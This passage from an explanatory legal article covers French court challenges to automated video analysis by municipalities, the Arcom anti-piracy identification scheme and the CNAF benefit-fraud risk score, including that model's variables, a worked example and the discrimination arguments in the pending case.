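Nice had contested only the part of the CNIL's opinion that concerned schools, but the court's reasoning applies to any systematic, automated analysis of images from public cameras. In June 2024 an urgent-applications judge at the Conseil d'État had taken a similar approach to Veesion, whose software scans supermarket footage for suspicious behaviour. The judge held that supermarkets fell outside the Olympic trial and so could not use its rules to justify the analysis, as FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec report.

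### BriefCam and the response in Parliament

Earlier cases about municipal software concerned BriefCam, a video-analysis product with a facial-recognition function. On 14 November 2023 Disclose revealed that the interior ministry's services were using video-analysis software, which led the CNIL to inspect the ministry and, a year later, to issue a formal notice (CNIL, 2024). Associations and trade unions also filed urgent liberty applications asking the Tribunal administratif de Lille to stop Roubaix from using BriefCam, and the Tribunal administratif de Nice to stop Nice from using BriefCam and another product, Wintics.

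In Normandy, claimants asked the Tribunal administratif de Caen to make Cœur Côte Fleurie, a grouping of municipalities, stop using BriefCam and deposit its copy of the software with the CNIL. On 22 November 2023 the court ordered the grouping to delete the data it had gathered with the software, according to CNPP's *Rapport d'expertise technique* (2023), an expert report for the grouping. The order was provisional and open to appeal.

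In a full ruling on 24 January 2025, the administrative court in Grenoble held that a small town's use of BriefCam was unlawful because the system lacked a clear purpose and was disproportionate. Parliament could resolve the problem in the Nice case by passing a statute authorising the software, but a town would still have to define what it wanted the software for and show that the intrusion was justified.

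Two weeks after the Nice ruling, the Senate received a bill from the Assemblée nationale to regulate shopkeepers' use of automated video analysis against theft (Sénat, *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'utilisation par les commerçants d'outils d'analyse*, 2026). On 12 May 2026, senators introduced a bill to make the technology generally available for public cameras, and this bill went to the Senate's law committee (Assemblée nationale, *Étapes de lecture*, 2026).

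The government preferred to build on the Olympic trial. Its first attempt to prolong the trial, in a transport-security law, failed in April 2025 when the Constitutional Council struck out the provision on procedural grounds. The law on the 2030 Olympics then extended the trial to the end of 2027. In March 2026 the interior ministry proposed expanding it further, including local use of the software, in a public-order bill known as Ripost. Article 19 of the bill, published by the Sénat as *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates aux phénomènes troublant* (2026), would prolong the trial and widen its scope. The Senate passed the bill on 26 May and the Assemblée nationale on 15 July, according to *Restructurations via le projet de loi RIPOST* (2026), a commentary by the customs officers' union Solidaires Douanes. A joint committee agreed on a common text on 20 July, and the bill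 reached its last parliamentary stage the next day, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mardi 21 juillet 2026* (2026).

As with drones, late publication can defeat a challenge. During the Paris Olympics, the prefect of police signed an order on 25 July 2024 authorising automated video analysis from 26 July until 11 August, but did not publish it until 30 July. La Quadrature du Net complained to the CNIL, which reminded the interior ministry of its duty to publish such orders and closed the case.

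### Arcom and the owners of IP addresses

Arcom, the regulator for audiovisual and digital communication, has run France's scheme against online piracy since it replaced an earlier agency, Hadopi, in 2022. Rights-holders' organisations send it the IP addresses used to share protected works, together with information about the works. Arcom then obtains from internet providers the names, postal and email addresses and telephone numbers of the subscribers who were using those addresses. A decree of 5 March 2010 governs this data processing.

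The scheme has three stages. Arcom first warns the subscriber, who is legally responsible for preventing piracy over the connection. If it records another infringement within six months, it may send a second warning with proof of delivery. After a further infringement within a year of the second warning, it can refer the case to a prosecutor. The subscriber may then face a charge of gross negligence, a minor offence, or of counterfeiting, which is more serious.

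La Quadrature du Net and three associations of internet providers and users asked the prime minister to repeal the decree, and challenged the refusal implied by his silence. On 5 July 2021 the Conseil d'État rejected some of their arguments, including those based on the GDPR, but asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. It asked whether a court or independent body must approve access to a subscriber's identity in advance. If so, it asked whether the low sensitivity of names and contact details removed this requirement and, if not, whether a lighter check would be enough, such as an automated one supervised by an independent unit within the authority.

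The Court of Justice answered on 30 April 2024 that a State may require providers to keep everyone's IP addresses to combat ordinary offences, provided that nobody can combine them with other communications data to draw precise conclusions about people's private lives. The law must therefore require providers to keep IP addresses, identity details and other data strictly separate in secure systems, and a public authority other than the one seeking access must inspect those systems regularly.

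An authority may then identify a subscriber without prior approval. But Arcom also knows which works the subscriber is suspected of sharing, and repeated matches could reveal sensitive matters such as political opinions or sexual orientation. Arcom therefore needs approval from a court or independent body before it links a person's identity to such information for a third time. Software alone cannot give that approval. In a case about an ordinary offence, the reviewing body must refuse access that would allow precise conclusions about the person's private life.

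The Conseil d'État (2026) applied these answers on 30 April 2026 and found two defects in the decree. First, no law required internet providers to keep the data separately for ordinary offences. The culture minister argued that France's four main providers already did so, but, as in the first drone case, the court would not accept a description of current practice in place of a binding rule. Second, the decree allowed Arcom to link a subscriber's identity to suspected piracy for a third time without outside approval.

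The minister asked for twelve months to correct the rules. The court refused, because a national court may postpone the consequences of a breach of EU law only in exceptional circumstances and the minister had shown no compelling need. It ordered the prime minister to repeal the unlawful parts of the decree and set out what Arcom could do until new rules were in place.

For ordinary offences, including gross negligence, Arcom may ask a provider to identify a subscriber only if it has established that the provider kept the data separate in the way EU law requires. It does not have to check this for serious offences. The Conseil d'État's press release, *Protecting copyright from piracy*, gives counterfeiting as an example of a serious offence, but the ruling is narrower, requiring facts that point to counterfeiting and are grave enough to count as serious crime.

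Arcom may continue to link identities to the works concerned in order to send the first and second warnings. It may not make a third link without outside approval, however serious the suspected offence. In practice, Arcom cannot take repeat infringers through the final stage of the scheme until the government creates a procedure for obtaining that approval.

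## The challenge to the family-benefits risk score

The rulings on drones and on Nice's cameras were based on the lack of a required legal text. In the case against the CNAF's risk score, La Quadrature du Net and its allies use that argument only as a fallback. They mainly argue that the score is an automated decision of a kind the GDPR prohibits, uses too much personal data, and discriminates against poor households and single mothers.

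Fifteen organisations filed the case, no. 498440, on 15 October 2024. They included Amnesty International France, the disability association APF France handicap and a lawyers' union. In July they had asked the CNAF's director to end the scoring. The director did not reply, which counted as a refusal from 16 September. Ten more organisations joined in support in November 2025. La Quadrature du Net (2026) reported that the written exchanges would close at the end of January 2026, and expected a hearing that spring. No ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026.

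### From a benefit file to a check

Every month the CNAF scores each household that receives benefits, more than 13 million in total. The files also hold data on partners and children, so the claimants' first filing, *Application instituting proceedings* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, 2024), puts the number of people affected at 32.3 million, including 13.5 million children.

The score estimates how likely a household is to have received overpayments totalling at least €600 over six months or more. Most overpayments result from mistakes in declarations, and the CAFs classified only 7% of their score-based checks in 2024 as fraud.

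To build the model, the CNAF has inspectors check a random sample of files. It then compares the files that contain such an overpayment with those that do not, using logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each characteristic a weight. To score a household, the software adds the weights for that household's characteristics to a fixed constant. It converts the total, *z*, into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z).

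The weights are easier to read as odds ratios. A characteristic with an odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds of an overpayment, and one with a ratio of 0.5 halves them. Adding weights has the same effect as multiplying odds ratios.

Inspectors in each CAF receive a list of files ranked from highest to lowest score. They may depart from this order, for example to reduce travel between home visits or because of other information about a file. In 2024 the score led to 166,000 checks, according to the CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), a technical note on the latest model. That was under 1% of all checks, but most of the others were automatic comparisons with other agencies' data. Score-based checks made up 46% of inspectors' 91,000 on-site checks. The CAFs also check several thousand people a year at the request of the police, a practice that La Quadrature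 du Net (2026) challenged in a separate case in November 2026.

### The 2026 model and a worked example

The CNAF began using a new model in January 2026 and published its source code on 15 January. It consists of two formulas, model 1 and model 2, because a reform in March 2025 changed how claimants report their income. Quarterly declarations for the RSA, the minimum-income benefit, and the *prime d'activité*, the in-work benefit, are now pre-filled with data from employers and social-security bodies. Model 1 has 17 variables and covers the months before the change, while model 2 has 11 and covers the months after it. The final score is an average of the two, weighted by how many of the past 24 months each covers. The CNAF will stop using model 1 in March 2027.

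Take a single parent with two children under 16 who earns slightly less than the minimum wage. The parent receives more than €250 a month in *prime d'activité*, and between €200 and €1,400 a month in benefits overall. These are the odds ratios for that household:

| Characteristic | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single adult | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
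| *Prime d'activité* above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Income between 0.6 and 1 times the minimum wage | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Answered the question on maintenance payments | 1.9 | not used |
| All other variables | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Product** | **8.5** | **4.7** |

Under model 1, the household's odds are thus 8.5 times those of a household in the reference category for every variable; under model 2, they are 4.7 times as high. The CNAF's note omits the constant, so these ratios alone do not give an actual score. If the reference household scored 0.05 (odds of about 0.053), this household would have odds of 0.45 and a score of 0.31 under model 1, and a score of 0.20 under model 2. In January 2026, with about fourteen months under the old system and ten under the new one, its final score would be roughly 0.26.

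The maintenance variable has a ratio of 1.9 whether or not the claimant reports receiving maintenance. Only households that never had to answer the question get a neutral 1.0. In practice, the variable seems to pick out people who file quarterly declarations, as anyone on the *prime d'activité* must.

The previous model, which the CNAF designed in 2018 and rolled out from late 2019, had 41 variables, including data on disputes with the CAF and on the social profile of the claimant's municipality. For the new one, the CNAF ruled out sex, nationality, address, past checks and disputes, and how often claimants contacted their CAF. It considered disability benefits, but they dropped out during statistical selection. It also replaced data from 2015–2017 with 12,000 randomly checked files from 2021–2023, but kept the €600 target.

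### Whether the score is a decision

The claimants' argument under Article 22 of the GDPR depends on the SCHUFA judgment, in which the Court of Justice treated a credit score itself as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the results to lenders. Lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. The Court reasoned that people would lose protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because the lender could not explain a score that another company had calculated.

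Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh applies this to the CNAF. Software alone calculates the score, a high score puts a file on the inspectors' list, and inspectors have targets for the number of listed files they check. The CNAF replies that an inspector decides whether to open a check. In *Mémoire en réplique*, the claimants' reply of December 2025, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh disputes this using a table from the CNAF's own defence. Within twelve months of the calculation, the CAFs had checked 28% of people who scored between 0.6 and 0.7, 54% between 0.7 and 0.8, 60% between 0.8 and 0.9, and 63% above 0.9. The claimants stress that the rate rises steadily with the score, while the CNAF points to the 37% of people in the top band who were not checked.

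The CNAF set up an ethics committee in March 2025, with outside experts and associations among its members. A working group of the committee thought that the 37% suggested human choice, but it also warned of a "real risk" that a court would treat the score as an automated decision, according to the CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025). The same minutes record that inspectors check nearly all the files in the top 1%, and that the great majority of the files they check come from the top 5%. Inspectors therefore have some choice within the upper part of the list but seldom look below it, and the resemblance to SCHUFA is close for the highest-ranked files.

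The effect on claimants is harder to establish, because a high CNAF score leads to a check that may find nothing, whereas a bad credit score leads to the refusal of a loan. The CNAF argues that a check only requires people to answer an inspector's questions. The Défenseur des droits rejected this in observations to the court on 3 October 2025, describing checks as intrusive, worrying and potentially stigmatising. Inspectors on site can enter the home, examine documents and question neighbours. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh also cites research that the CNAF commissioned from the sociologist Vincent Dubois, who found that inspectors tended to treat selection by the algorithm as a presumption of fraud.

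Even if Article 22 applies, French law makes an exception for fully automated administrative decisions under certain conditions. The claimants answer that a score has no signature or named author, and that nobody notifies the person scored. They conclude that it is a decision under the GDPR but not under French administrative law, so the exception cannot cover it. This would have the awkward result that a CAF could let software refuse a benefit but not suggest whom a staff member should check. But the exception comes with duties to inform and explain, which are of little use to someone who does not know that a score exists.

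### Data and purpose

The claimants also argue that scoring millions of people every month is disproportionate to the system's aim, which they say is to recover overpayments and so carries less legal weight than fighting fraud. The CNAF says the system targets both errors and fraud, and also finds cases in which people received too little. A quarter of the sums that the CAFs correct go to benefit recipients, but the model is used to detect only overpayments. The CNAF defends that choice by citing its estimate that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments.

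The objection to particular variables was strong against the 2014 model, which counted a claimant's emails and web logins over the previous 18 months. It is weaker now that the CNAF has excluded such data. The claimants also argue that the CNAF could instead select people for checks at random or by criteria that its staff devise. Random checks would find the kind of overpayment the model is meant to detect in about 18% of files, the rate in the CNAF's sample. In tests in 2025, the new model found more of these overpayments than the old one, but the useful comparison for a court is with random selection. The CNAF plans to make that comparison only now that the model is in use.

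### Indirect discrimination and the internal study

Under the French anti-discrimination law of 27 May 2008, a neutral rule that particularly disadvantages a protected group is indirectly discriminatory unless it pursues a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. The protected grounds include sex, family situation, disability, origin and particular vulnerability due to a person's economic situation. Claimants must present facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant must then justify the practice.

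The CNAF contends that the burden of proof shifts only when identified victims sue. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh cites Court of Justice rulings that applied the rule to associations acting without an identified victim. The Défenseur des droits accepted that the claimants had raised a presumption of indirect discrimination. It added that nobody could require them to document the exact effects of a model whose code they had no legal means of obtaining.

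The most important evidence comes from the CNAF's statistics department, which gave the ethics committee a study of "personas", or claimant profiles, in October 2025. For each group, the study compares its share of all claimants with its share of the top 5% of scores, under both the 2018 model and the new one, and with its share of the score-based checks launched in 2024. It also looks at a simpler method, selecting the 5% of files with the largest benefits. The claimants filed it in December. These are some of the results for the 2018 model:

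| Group | All claimants | Top 5% of scores | Score-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the RSA | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Receives the *prime d'activité* | 33% | 56% | 56% |
| Receives three or more benefits | 19% | 49% | 54% |
| File-holder unemployed | 10% | 20% | 22% |
| Receives the disabled-child allowance | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| One adult, foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Single parent | 16% | 43% | 49% |
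| Single mother | 14% | 40% | 45% |

In its brief of 20 January 2026, the CNAF questioned whether its own study was reliable or significant. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en observations*, the claimants' answer ten days later, points out that the study covered all benefit claimants in 2024, so sampling error cannot explain the gaps. The figures on actual checks are also hard to dismiss, since they do not depend on where the study set its cut-off.

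The gaps do not amount to discrimination if the CNAF can justify them. It told the ethics committee that the model follows the features of benefits that cause errors, not social groups as such (*Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes*, 2025). The CNAF found a large, prolonged overpayment in 31% of single parents' files, compared with 18% for all claimants. Single parents account for 27% of all such cases but 49% of the checks. A ranking magnifies differences in average risk because inspectors start at the top, where households with several risk factors are concentrated.

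The CNAF plans to carry out more score-based checks, and the working group noted that this would reduce the share of single parents among those checked. It expected that share to be about 50% if the CAFs checked the highest-scoring 1% of households, and 40–43% if they checked the highest-scoring 5%. However, the CAFs would check about four times as many single parents at 5% as at 1%.

The dispute is therefore about whether targeting is necessary. The CNAF cites its limited staff and notes that random selection would mean more checks on households with no income, which make fewer mistakes. The claimants reply that the State made these benefits complicated and cannot use the resulting errors to justify checking poor people more often. A member of the ethics committee suggested comparing targeted checks with a campaign to prevent overpayments, which would be a good test of necessity.

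The Défenseur des droits considered that the CNAF had not provided enough information to show that the extra checks were necessary and appropriate, and so had not disproved indirect discrimination. La Quadrature du Net overstated this finding when it said the ombudsman had "confirmed" the discrimination. The claimants also assert in their reply that the ombudsman saw no proof of a legitimate aim, but the ombudsman, who was criticising the means, calls sound management of public money and the fight against fraud legitimate objectives in the passage they quote.

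### Direct discrimination

Direct discrimination occurs when a system treats people worse because of a protected characteristic, or because of a criterion inseparable from one. The claimants rely here on the 2014 model, the most recent version whose weights they had seen when they sued. In that model, the odds ratio was 1.85 for a recent separation, divorce or bereavement and 1.55 for children over 19. Since women head about 93% of the single-parent households registered with the CAFs, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh argues that such criteria target women directly.

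This is the weakest of the claims about sex. A criterion that also applies to single fathers is not inseparable from being a woman, and the study found that single fathers were over-represented too, heading 1% of households but receiving 5% of the checks. The figures fit indirect discrimination better.

The claim is even harder to make against the new model, which no longer has a variable for separation and puts 98% of single parents in a broad category with an odds ratio of 1.0. The working group concluded that the variable that includes this category did not directly discriminate against single parents, though it found the categories confusing. The ratio of 1.0 is only a reference point. Couples in which both partners work have a ratio of 0.8, so these single parents' odds are 25% higher than theirs, but so are those of a single person without children.

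The claim based on economic vulnerability is stronger, because the new model explicitly raises the score of people who receive the RSA or the *prime d'activité*. The CNAF acknowledges that these variables reflect recipients' economic situation, but argues that it cannot avoid them when the benefits depend on income. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh replies that using income to calculate a benefit does not disadvantage anyone, whereas using it to select people for checks does. The claimants argue that a protected criterion that raises the score is enough to establish direct discrimination. The CNAF maintains that the 2008 law allows such criteria if they are necessary and appropriate to a legitimate aim. If the court agrees with the CNAF, this claim will raise much the same question as the indirect discrimination claim.

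### A new model during the case

When the claimants sued, the CAFs were using the 2018 model, whose code the CNAF refused to release. The commission on access to documents had accepted the refusal because disclosure could help people evade fraud checks. The claimants therefore had to infer how the model worked from versions from 2010 and 2014, and they asked the court to order the CNAF to produce the code. Five days after publishing the new model, the CNAF filed a brief that still defended the secrecy of the code and did not mention the publication.

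The effect of replacing the 2018 model depends on what the claimants are challenging. They say it is the CNAF's decision to score benefit recipients at all, and that each model is only a version of that decision. On that view the case continues, and in any event, since 2019 the Conseil d'État has judged refusals to repeal a regulation by the rules in force on the date of its decision. If the court instead treated each model as a separate decision, the challenge to the 2018 version would lose most of its purpose.

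Under a 2021 ruling, a court that rejects an annulment action can still repeal a regulation that has become unlawful since its adoption. As a last resort, the claimants have asked the Conseil d'État to repeal the regulation on this basis, with effect from 1 January 2026. To support this request, they can use the new model's published weights and the internal study, which also covers that model's results. The ethics committee saw little difference between the old and new models for most groups. Single parents make up 43% of the highest-scoring 5% under model 1, the same as in 2018, and 40% under model 2.

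The claimants have proposed questions for a preliminary reference on two points. The first is whether Article 22 covers a public body's risk score when a threshold determines who goes on a list for checks. The second is whether the burden of proof shifts in cases of sex discrimination in social security, where the relevant directive does not mention such a shift, and whether associations can rely on it without an identified victim. Bastien Le Querrec of La Quadrature du Net wants an answer that would apply across Europe.

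A reference to the Court of Justice also has a tactical advantage, because that court has interpreted "decision" and health data broadly. The CNAF cites earlier Conseil d'État rulings that took a narrower view of health data. The Conseil d'État refused to refer questions in the ALICEM and drone cases, but a reference in the Arcom case led to a partial victory for La Quadrature du Net. The final ruling in that case came almost five years after the reference. An annulment action does not suspend the system it challenges, so the CAFs could continue to use the score in the meantime.
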